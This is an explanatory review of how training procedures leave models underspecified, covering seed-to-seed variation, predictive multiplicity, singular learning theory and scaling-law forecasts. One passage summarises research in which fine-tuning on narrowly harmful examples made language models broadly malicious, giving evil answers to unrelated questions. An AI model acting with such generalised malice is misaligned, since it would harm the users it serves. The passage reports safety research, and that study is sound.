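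For image recognition, they used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of a common network, ResNet-50. They also took a larger network, BiT, which had already been trained on a much bigger collection, and ran the last stage of its training 30 times. The stress tests included the most strongly corrupted versions of the ImageNet test pictures and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and places.

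| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures had no clear relation to its accuracy on corrupted ones. The effect was much weaker on ObjectNet, where BiT copies that were more accurate on ordinary pictures tended to do somewhat better. Other researchers had found that larger models trained on more data do better on both ordinary pictures and stress tests. That is a reason to prefer a larger model, but it doesn't help in choosing between copies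 of the same model.

The language experiments used BERT, a network that learns from large amounts of text before further training on a specific task. The team trained five copies from scratch and ran the task-specific training 20 times on each, producing 100 models. One task was to work out whether a pronoun referred to a person named by profession or to someone else in the sentence. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test changed the pronoun's gender and measured how much the answer shifted for each profession. The correlation between these shifts and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so the seed mattered about as much as the choice of model. Accuracy on the task was almost unrelated to the strength of the stereotype, so a model can learn the task well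 without relying heavily on gender stereotypes.

The medical evidence is less uniform. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data, probably not by chance, although there were only 287 such pictures. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions varied by patients' skin type, but the variation was hard to attribute to small samples for only one of the four types tested. That result is weak because it was one of four tests and had a p-value of 0.03.

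Varying only the seed probably understates how differently equally accurate models can behave. A designer also makes arbitrary choices about the step size, the data format and much else, and D'Amour and colleagues suspect that varying these too would reveal a far larger Rashomon set. The spread matters more when the stress test resembles real use. For example, a hospital that will never buy the new camera can ignore how the copies handle pictures from it.

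### Small models can be underspecified too

The first example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper has only two parameters. The standard SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D,

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the average number of days a person remains infectious. At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts can reveal only this difference.

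An epidemic model with a transmission rate β of 1.15 per day and an infectious period D of 1 day has the same early growth rate, 0.15 per day, as one with β = 0.2 and D = 20. But the height of the peak depends on βD, the number of people that one case infects at the start. The standard formula for the largest share infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which gives 0.9% for the first model and 40% for the second. In a city of a million people, the two models would fit the early data equally well but predict about 9,000 and 400,000 simultaneous infections.

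D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR model itself, so the formula was exactly right. They used gradient descent to fit β and D to the early weeks, and the predicted epidemic depended on the starting value of D. Better measurements of early infections would hardly have helped. Epidemiologists solve the problem with data from other sources, such as how long patients shed the virus and how often people meet.

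The second small model is a linear formula for predicting a medical trait from a person's genes. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that analysts group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 formulas for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with randomly chosen representatives of the groups. The formulas were about equally accurate in British people from the same source as the training data. Their accuracy varied much more in people of other backgrounds, and their ranking in the first population was only weakly correlated with their ranking in the second (0.135). The usual rule for picking representatives did no better than random choice in people of other backgrounds.

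Several parameter settings can fit the data equally well even when the hypothesis space is small, and this is almost unavoidable when it is large. When a model has more adjustable parameters than observations, many settings usually fit the data perfectly. Adding still more parameters can nevertheless reduce the error on new data, an effect called double descent. D'Amour and colleagues mathematically analysed a simplified network with more parameters than observations. Two copies with different random inner weights have the same error on ordinary data, but for either copy there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and leaves the other's almost unchanged.

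### Conflicting predictions about the same people

Two models can also be equally accurate on a test set and still disagree about individual examples in it. Any two of the ResNet-50 copies had nearly identical accuracy on the ordinary test pictures but gave different labels to 16% of them. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this *predictive multiplicity* and propose two measures of it. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if someone replaced the current model with one other model from the Rashomon set. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one model in the set would change.

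Their smallest example has 100 people described by two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. People with neither feature or both have a negative outcome, and people with exactly one have a positive outcome. No linear rule can classify all four groups correctly. The best linear rules each misclassify one group, and there are four such rules, one for each group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Everyone's prediction depends on the choice of rule, so ambiguity is 100%.

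Marx and colleagues studied eight data sets from the United States on whether people accused or convicted of crimes would be arrested again or miss a court date. They used only linear classifiers, which add up points for characteristics such as age and number of previous offences. They calculated ambiguity exactly by finding, for each person, the most accurate classifier that reversed that person's prediction and checking whether its error was within the margin.

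The best classifier for a data set covering the COMPAS risk scores was wrong in about a third of cases. Replacing it with a classifier one percentage point less accurate could change 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one classifier within one percentage point of the best one's accuracy. This second share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight data sets. It also differed between groups. In data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

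Models with higher error rates can disagree about more cases. When two models disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of cases they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong 1% of the time can disagree about at most 2% of cases, while two that are each wrong a third of the time could disagree about two-thirds. Some of the ambiguity in the arrest data therefore reflects how hard it is to predict the outcome from 18 characteristics.

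Ambiguity is also a worst-case measure, because it counts a person if even one unusual classifier reverses the prediction. When Marx and colleagues compared 1,100 logistic regressions fitted by a standard program with different settings, ambiguity in the COMPAS data was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. They warn that a casual check like this can miss most of the problem. The low figures also suggest that ordinary fitting methods find only a small part of the Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) supports this reading. The study generated sets of models by varying different sources of randomness in training. On tabular data, the methods that produced the largest sets also produced models that agreed more on individual cases.

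Yes-or-no predictions can hide disagreement too. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) constructs two classifiers that agree on every yes-or-no prediction, although one puts a particular person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A doctor or judge who sees the probability would treat those two figures very differently.

### Retrained language models

Language models predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and researchers can compare the probabilities assigned to it by copies of a model trained with different random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the copies differ at each stage of training.

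At first, the copies all treat every token as about equally likely. They converge until about step 256 as they learn how common each word is. They then diverge until about step 2,000 as they begin to use the preceding text, even though every copy's predictions are improving. After that, copies of the larger models slowly converge again, while copies of the smallest ones finish about as different as they started. Copies agree most on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the", and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

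Overall loss is a poor guide to how differently two trained models will behave. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of only 0.008 across seeds. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy still varied greatly when the models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

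Averages over many tasks can be steadier across seeds than results on a single test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from training on artificial sequences first. With three different seeds, the ordinary models' average scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, and the artificial sequences raised the average by almost the same amount each time. But their effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with a single seed could have concluded that they harm or help grammar.

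The widest gap between familiar and unfamiliar data comes from speech recognition. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a speech recogniser built on a language model to 460 hours of recorded audiobooks six times, each with a different random seed. Every copy started from the same weights, so the seed could change only the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training, a technique called dropout. The copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied set of recordings. The copy with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

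The seed also affected how fairly the system treated different speakers. Error rates for Black speakers, the worst-served ethnic group, differed by up to 4.68 points between copies, while the 95% interval normally reported for a single copy was 1.76 points wide. That interval accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for randomness in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar ratio for a language model, with variation between training runs roughly twice the usual sampling error. It treats retraining with a new seed as a control condition, because the resulting spread shows how much results vary when only the seed changes.

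More varied training data reduced the spread between seeds. With 460 hours of recordings, Ginjala and colleagues found that the seed had more effect than how strongly the system compresses audio in 23 of 30 comparisons. When they increased the recordings to 960 hours and included more difficult speech, that fell to 6 of 30. Making three passes through the original 460 hours did not reduce the spread. A larger version of the model still varied across three seeds, by 2.66 points on Common Voice and 0.06 on audiobooks.

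All these models are small by current standards, and researchers rarely retrain larger ones just to compare seeds because each run is so expensive. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that copies of larger models are more alike. The speech results suggest that greater size doesn't remove the differences on unfamiliar data, though three seeds are too few to tell how large those differences are.

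### What settles the choice

A training procedure always returns some function, even when the data leave thousands open. *Inductive bias* is its tendency to return some functions rather than others that fit equally well. Four methods fitted to the seedling show how strong this tendency can be:

| Curve through all four points | Height at week 2.5 (cm) | Height at week 10 (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 4.8 | 216 |
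| Cubic with the extra term, c = −0.04 | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| Network with three neurons | 5.0 | 20 |
| Gaussian kernel, standard deviation 1, almost no penalty | 5.1 | 0 |

The four curves stay close together between the measurements. Beyond the measured range, the highest power of x dominates the polynomials, the network continues its last straight segment, and the kernel method returns to zero. These forecasts come from the form of each model rather than from the plant's behavior.

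Better engineering could not remove inductive bias. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical review of a theory of universal prediction, argues that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, because without them past data would imply nothing about new cases. Some researchers explain the success of deep networks by a bias towards simple functions, which would suit data with a simple structure. The review accepts this explanation only as a starting point, since which functions count as simple depends on how they are described.

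The bias can come from the search rule as well as from the form of the function. In the regression on weeks and days, gradient descent from zero ended at 0.032 and 0.224, the pair with the smallest sum of squares among all that fit, although nobody had specified a preference for small coefficients. The training data also affect which solution the search reaches. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained language models on facts embedded in varying sentence templates and tested them on new combinations. At every level of variety in the data, functions that handled the new combinations correctly had the lowest possible training loss, but the variety affected whether and how quickly training found one.

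Designers can supply some of the missing information. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a network that predicts kidney injury from the records of 703,782 hospital patients. Copies of the network relied to different degrees on when staff had ordered blood tests, which depends on hospital routine as well as the patient's health. When the researchers removed the time stamps and retrained the network, it was just as accurate on the ordinary test. Underspecification lets designers make such a change with little loss of accuracy, because the Rashomon set may already contain a model with the desired property. Designers can also restrict the shape of the function, for example by requiring that predicted risk never fall as blood pressure rises.

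Averaging several models is a less targeted remedy that reduces the influence of any one seed. D'Amour and colleagues warn that the average may do worse than one carefully chosen model if some of the models handle new conditions badly. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) instead look for regions where accurate models disagree, use validation data to correct the biased ones, and train a single interpretable model on the reconciled predictions. This gives people more consistent answers, but only for the kinds of cases the validation data cover.

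All these remedies require designers to know what the training procedure leaves undetermined and which outcomes it favours. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which experts did not know this. *Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. When the examples are harmful in one narrow way, a language model can fit them either by learning to produce only that kind of harmful example or by becoming malicious in general. The models often learned the general behaviour and gave stereotypically evil answers to unrelated questions. Experts had failed to predict this in a pre-registered survey.

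Soligo and colleagues obtained the narrow solution by adding a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty to the loss. When they compared the two solutions inside the model, the general one had a lower loss, withstood disturbances better, and had more influence on the model's predictions for text like its original training data. They describe the general solution as more efficient and more stable, which would explain why ordinary fine-tuning tends to find it.

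Retraining with new seeds would not have warned the experts, because the models shared the bias that the experts were wrong about. Different fine-tuned models converged on the same internal representation of general misalignment, so the outcome was consistent, whereas results on pixelated pictures and unfamiliar speech varied widely. Soligo and colleagues' measurements explain the bias after the fact, but it is not yet known whether the same measurements, taken before training, would predict how a model generalises from a different set of examples.

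## How far can theory predict what training will produce?

Once the gardener has decided to fit a straight line and chosen which weeks to measure, a statistician can work out how the estimated slope will behave before anyone plants the seed, provided the assumptions hold. Theorists can't yet calculate which function a large neural network will learn from its data, but they can do so for some simplified networks, and they can forecast certain averages for real ones.

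### Why counting parameters fails

Classical learning theory doesn't try to predict the function itself. It puts a limit on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a function's error rate on new cases and its error rate on the training cases. The simplest limit applies when a procedure could return any of M functions. With n training cases drawn at random, there is at least a 95% chance that no function in the set has a gap larger than

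√((ln M + ln 40)/(2n)).

M grows quickly with the number of parameters. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, a rule with two parameters has at most 2⁶⁴ versions. With 50,000 training cases, the formula then limits the gap to 2.2 percentage points. For a network with 1.6 million parameters, the same formula gives a limit of about 1,900 percentage points. Theorists call this limit *vacuous* because it is correct but useless, since no error rate can exceed 100%.

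More refined theories replace the count M with a measure of how flexible the functions are. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of cases that the functions can label in every possible way. *Rademacher complexity* is how well the best-fitting function matches random labels on average, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. Either measure gives a useful limit only if the functions can't fit noise.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether networks can fit random labels. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the scrambled data without changing the settings.

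| Network | Parameters | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorised labels that had nothing to do with the pictures, and training took only a little longer than usual. On new pictures they did no better than guessing. They also learned to match labels to pictures made entirely of random noise. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

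*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this defeats the classical account. If the procedure could return only simple functions, training error and test error would be close. Random labels force the test error up, so the training error would also be high, but it is almost zero. Any limit on the gap between the two errors that depends only on the set of possible functions must therefore be at least 90 points, which is Inception's gap on random labels, even though the same network's gap on the true labels is 14 points.

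*Regularisation*, the general name for measures against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, doesn't explain why the network generalises either. Penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped pictures raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalised fairly well without these measures. Zhang and colleagues also considered *uniform stability*, which limits how much the result can change when one training case changes. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the network that learned something from the one that memorised noise.

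The experiment does not rule out limits that depend on the data and the search rule as well as the set of functions. Such limits would have to describe the procedure's inductive bias, because that bias determines which of the many perfect fits the procedure returns.

### Error that falls twice

In *double descent*, a model's error on new data first falls as the model gains parameters, then rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. The textbook account of overfitting includes only the first fall and the rise.

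A regression is enough to produce it. Suppose an outcome is an exact weighted sum of 60 independent, normally distributed measurements with mean zero, and the variance of the outcome is 1. The first five measurements account for half of this variance, and the other 55 share the rest equally. An analyst has 40 cases and fits a regression without an intercept to the first p measurements. When p exceeds 40, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the analyst takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent from zero would also find. Let s be the share of the variance that comes from the measurements left out. The expected squared error on a new case is

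39s/(39 − p) for p up to 38, and

(1 − s)(1 − 40/p) + s(p − 1)/(p − 41) for p from 42 to 60.

| Measurements used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 38 | 7.8 |
| 39 to 41 | Infinite |
| 42 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.33 |

With 40 measurements per case, only one set of coefficients fits all 40 cases exactly. It often contains very large positive and negative values whose effects cancel out on the training cases but not on new ones. With 60 measurements, the analyst can choose among infinitely many exact fits, and the smallest one has modest coefficients.

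Even when error falls a second time, the largest model isn't always the best. If the first five measurements accounted for 90% of the variance, a regression on those five would have an error of 0.11, while the regression on all 60 would still have an error of 0.33. The second fall also depends on the analyst preferring small coefficients, because other exact fits to the same 40 cases can have any error. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't predict error well, even in a linear model.

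### When no single setting is best

The large-sample theory behind standard errors is hard to apply to networks for a different reason. It assumes that one parameter setting is best and that every small move away from it changes the model's predictions. Under these assumptions, the estimates follow a bell curve around the best setting. The width of the curve is determined by the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to each parameter.

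Suppose the gardener models the height gained since week 0 as

f(x) = a·b·x.

One of the smallest possible networks has one weight, a, going into a neuron and another, b, coming out, and its output for input x is abx. Raising a changes the output at the rate bx, and raising b changes it at the rate ax. With normal errors of variance σ², the Fisher information matrix for one observation is the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), multiplied by the average of x² and divided by σ².

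The determinant of that last matrix is a²b² − (ab)², which is zero for all a and b. The standard theory obtains the variance of the estimates from the inverse of the Fisher matrix, and a matrix with zero determinant has no inverse. The function itself can still be estimated. If the plant grows 1.6 cm a week, enough data will fix the product ab at 1.6. But the data can't determine a and b separately, because a = 1, b = 1.6 fits exactly as well as a = 2, b = 0.8 or a = −4, b = −0.4.

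*The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a model *regular* at a parameter setting if the Fisher matrix there is positive-definite, and therefore invertible, and *singular* otherwise. The gardener can make this model regular by replacing the product ab with a single parameter c and estimating c. A real network has no such simple replacement. In the three-neuron network for the seedling, doubling the weight and offset going into a neuron and halving the weight coming out doesn't change the function. If the outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weight and offset have no effect. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) notes that many-layered networks are singular in general.

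Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* deals with such models. It takes a Bayesian approach, which starts from a spread of prior probability over the parameters. The *free energy* Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to n observations, averaged over that prior, so a lower value means a better account of the data. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) gives the formula

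Fₙ = nL₀ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where L₀ is the loss per observation at the best settings and O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. The *learning coefficient* λ is the effective complexity of the model. For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1. For singular models λ is generally smaller, and m depends on how the best settings are arranged.

The model a·b·x has two parameters, so the formula for regular models would give λ = 1. If the true slope is 1.6, the best settings form a smooth curve, and λ is ½, as it would be for a regular model with one parameter. If the true slope is zero, the best settings form two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0, and λ is still ½ but m is 2. With 1,000 observations, and leaving out the bounded terms, the penalty for complexity is 6.9 when calculated from the parameter count, 3.5 when the true slope is 1.6, and 1.5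 when it is zero.

A network's effective complexity therefore depends on the function it has to learn, and when that function is simple, many of the network's parameters can be redundant. The learning coefficient also governs the Bayesian error on new data, which helps explain how a network with far more parameters than examples can still predict well.

Applying the theory to a particular large network is much harder. Researchers know the exact coefficients for a few families, such as networks with no nonlinear steps, but *Learning Capacity* (2023) describes the calculation for modern deep networks as daunting. The theory also averages over all plausible parameter settings, whereas training produces only one. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines a version of λ for the neighbourhood of a single setting. This version suits a trained network better, but researchers can calculate it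 only after training the network.

### A limit in which the result is a formula

Theorists can write down the trained function in one important case. Near its starting weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. This expression is linear in the weights, though it can curve in any way as x changes. If the weights move so little that the approximation holds throughout training, fitting the network amounts to fitting a linear regression. With a squared loss, very small steps and a starting output of zero, the fully trained network is

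f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y.

X is the set of training inputs, y is their measured outputs, and x is a new input. K is the *neural tangent kernel*, defined for two inputs x and x′ as K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). It is large when the same small changes to the weights would push both outputs in the same direction. K(X, X) is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and K(x, X) is the row of kernel values for the new input paired with each training input.

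The formula is kernel ridge regression without the penalty. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs. An analyst could calculate the weights in advance from the inputs and the starting network, as the gardener could for the line. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) reports that theorists have used this limit to predict test error accurately, and that it reproduces double descent.

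A network approaches the limit as its layers become infinitely wide, if its starting weights are scaled in the usual way, in proportion to 1/√width. Each weight then changes very little during training, but there are so many weights that their combined effect on the output is large.

Depending on its starting weights, the model a·b·x can also stay near those weights or move away from them during training. Its tangent kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, and when gradient descent takes very small steps, a² − b² stays constant.

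| Start | Finish, with ab = 1.6 | Kernel at start | Kernel at finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 100, b = 0 | a ≈ 100, b = 0.016 | 10,000xx′ | 10,000xx′ |
| a = 0.1, b = 0 | a ≈ 1.27, b ≈ 1.26 | 0.01xx′ | 3.2xx′ |

Theorists call training *lazy* when the kernel stays almost the same, as in the first row, and *rich* when it changes substantially, as in the second. Both runs end with the function 1.6x because only one slope fits the data. In a larger network, where many functions fit, training with a changing kernel can reach a different function than training with a nearly fixed one.

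Real networks generally leave the lazy regime because they *learn features*, meaning that their internal responses to an input change during training and adapt to patterns in the data. The formula excludes feature learning because it fixes the kernel at the start, so it often overestimates how much data a network needs. Even an infinitely wide network learns features if designers shrink the final layer's starting weights in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width, but its kernel then changes during training and the formula no longer applies.

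Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model stays close to the lazy regime. If so, the formula may describe fine-tuning better than the long initial training that precedes it.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues treat these results as parts of an emerging science they call *learning mechanics*. They compare it with the physics of gases, where a simple law relates pressure, volume and temperature without reference to individual molecules. They want mathematical laws for averages over many weights and examples, derived from the equations of training and accurate in typical cases. Classical learning theorists instead look for guarantees that hold in the worst case.

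They offer five lines of evidence. One is solvable models, including the lazy network and the *deep linear network*. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, so it is a larger version of a·b·x. Under suitable starting conditions, it learns the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later, and ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Another line of evidence comes from limits such as infinite width.

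Simple laws that researchers find by measurement are a third. The loss can curve much more steeply in some directions than in others, and its greatest curvature is its *sharpness*. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent overshoots by more each time if the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size. The loss for the gardener's line has a sharpness of 8.4, so gradient descent settles only if the step size is below 0.238, which is why 0.1 worked and 0.3 failed. In a network, the sharpness changes during training. When researchers train typical networks on all the data at once, it rises to about 2 divided by the step size and then hovers there, a pattern called the *edge of stability*. Theorists can partly explain why the sharpness stops rising, but they have no quantitative explanation for why it rises in realistic networks.

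The fourth line of evidence has the clearest practical use. Designers must choose *hyperparameters*, settings such as the step size and the scale of the starting weights, and trying many values on a large network takes a lot of computation. The theory of wide networks that learn features indicates how these settings should change with width, so designers can tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one, where they remain close to the best.

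Finally, different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and internal representations tend to become more similar as models grow. Simon and colleagues caution that no one knows how far this convergence goes and that the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it. Any claim of convergence must also account for the ResNet-50 copies that scored alike on ordinary pictures but very differently on pixelated ones.

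The paper answers several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. The paper replies that researchers now have far more successful systems to measure and that many more people are working on the problem. It accepts that a full account of large language models is a long way off, but argues that theories of their components are already useful. Some critics say the field needs a theory of data instead, and the paper says it needs both. Another objection is that AI will work out the theory by itself. The paper replies that progress will probably come from people working with AI, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

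The most important objection for predicting behaviour is that people care about what a model does, and laws about curvature and average loss are too low-level to predict that. Simon and colleagues largely concede this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities and goals to psychology, and they expect all three to be necessary. A successful learning mechanics could predict how low a network's loss will go without predicting whether the network will recognise a bird in a street.

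### Scaling laws for loss

The aggregate that developers forecast most often is the loss itself. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or the computation used in training. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the most widely used form for language models:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant e is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Developers estimate e, a, b, α and β from small training runs and use the formula to forecast a large one.

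In a simpler version, the reducible part of the loss is proportional to C^(−β), where C is the training computation in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). If β is 0.05, ten times as much computation lowers the reducible loss by 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by 29%.

A scaling law is a closed-form model of a learned system, and developers use it to forecast results beyond the measured range. These forecasts can be very accurate. A team called Marin built Delphi, a series of language models that share one recipe and range in training compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. *About Delphi*, a description by FriendliAI, which hosts the models, reports that a pre-registered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less computation than the largest one. The 0.2% figure comes from people promoting the models, but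 pre-registration makes it more credible.

Sometimes the whole course of training is predictable. Bergsma (2026), in *Scaling with Collapse*, reports that the training curves of efficiently trained models of different sizes fall onto a common curve after rescaling. A run that departs from this curve probably has a fault, which developers can catch early.

Nobody can yet derive the exponents from the data and the architecture in realistic cases. Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem, although they see some recent progress. Developers therefore have to fit the curve to small runs first, and no theory predicts when it will bend. David Cox's warning about forecasts made without an understanding of the process applies here, though a curve that has held over several orders of magnitude is better evidence than four measurements of a seedling.

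### From loss to particular tasks

A low loss means that a model predicts text well on average, but users want to know whether it can solve a maths problem or answer a question. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results for 46 tasks from an earlier study. They checked whether scores lay close to a straight line, the easiest pattern to extrapolate, after a simple transformation of the loss. Scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores either got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or suddenly jumped.

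Even which training dataset looked better could depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another at the same loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead of web text, the order reversed. On another test, CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in a second, which used different models and more answer choices.

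Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers measure the trend. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, researchers found no trend in one study, but its models covered only a narrow range of losses. A trend appeared in another study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they say better methods may overcome the problems. The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and models, so it isn't a general success rate for scaling laws.

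Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They skip the loss and relate a task's accuracy Q directly to training computation:

−log Q = A/C^α.

Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly and α is 0.3. Increasing computation tenfold halves −log Q and raises accuracy to 71%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 84%. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores zero.

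They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. On 12 benchmarks, its forecasts for larger runs were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The errors ranged from 0.5 points on science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A more flexible formula, whose curve has a bend, was slightly less accurate, with an average error of 2.5 points.

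The two studies are compatible because they tested different conditions. For these forecasts, Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed, and predicted runs at most 6.7 times larger than those in the fit. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues looked at many more tasks, including some on which small models show no sign of improving. A formula can work well for a developer who changes only the scale of training and is already past the point where scores start to rise.

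Developers often need a forecast before that point. On GSM8K, the Delphi models score close to zero without hints until about 10²² FLOPs, so the results below that scale show almost no trend to fit a curve to. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the test easier by adding hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden. With half the words showing, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scores above 7%. Accuracy rises smoothly with both the amount of hinting and the size of the training run, so the researchers fit one S-shaped formula to both, then set the hinting to zero to predict accuracy without hints.

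Their best method lets a stronger model, which has seen the solution, influence each word of the answer. Using only Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, it forecast the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to within 3 percentage points. The true score was 25.9%, and a standard law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Marin forecast the loss of these Delphi models to within 0.2%, so a very accurate forecast of loss can accompany a poor forecast of what a model can do.

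Simpler hints reduced the median error from 21 points with standard laws to 4.3 across several model families and tests. The 21-point error is higher than standard laws usually produce, because van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases in which every model already scored above zero. The method also needs worked solutions, which may not exist for the abilities that developers most want to predict.

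All these forecasts concern models trained in a particular way. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the upper range of scores that models reach at each level of pre-training computation. They also ask how stable that range is as later stages of training improve.

### Replacing the formula with a network

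Hu and colleagues argue that the weakness of these laws lies in the formulas themselves. The usual logistic law for a task is

score = a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b,

where L is the average loss. A curve of this kind can only rise or fall between two levels, so it can't follow scores that improve and then get worse. Average loss also hides differences between models that predict different words well.

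Instead of using the formula, they trained a neural network with 19.5 million parameters to forecast training runs. It learned from 144 runs of language models with between 90 million and 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. It predicts the remaining scores of a new run from the scores in the first 20% of training, the amounts of computation between those scores, and the probabilities the language model assigns to individual words in a sample of text.

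The learned model that Hu and colleagues tested had a mean absolute error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic law. On tasks missing from its training data, it still did better than logistic laws fitted directly to those tasks. It correctly picked which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law.

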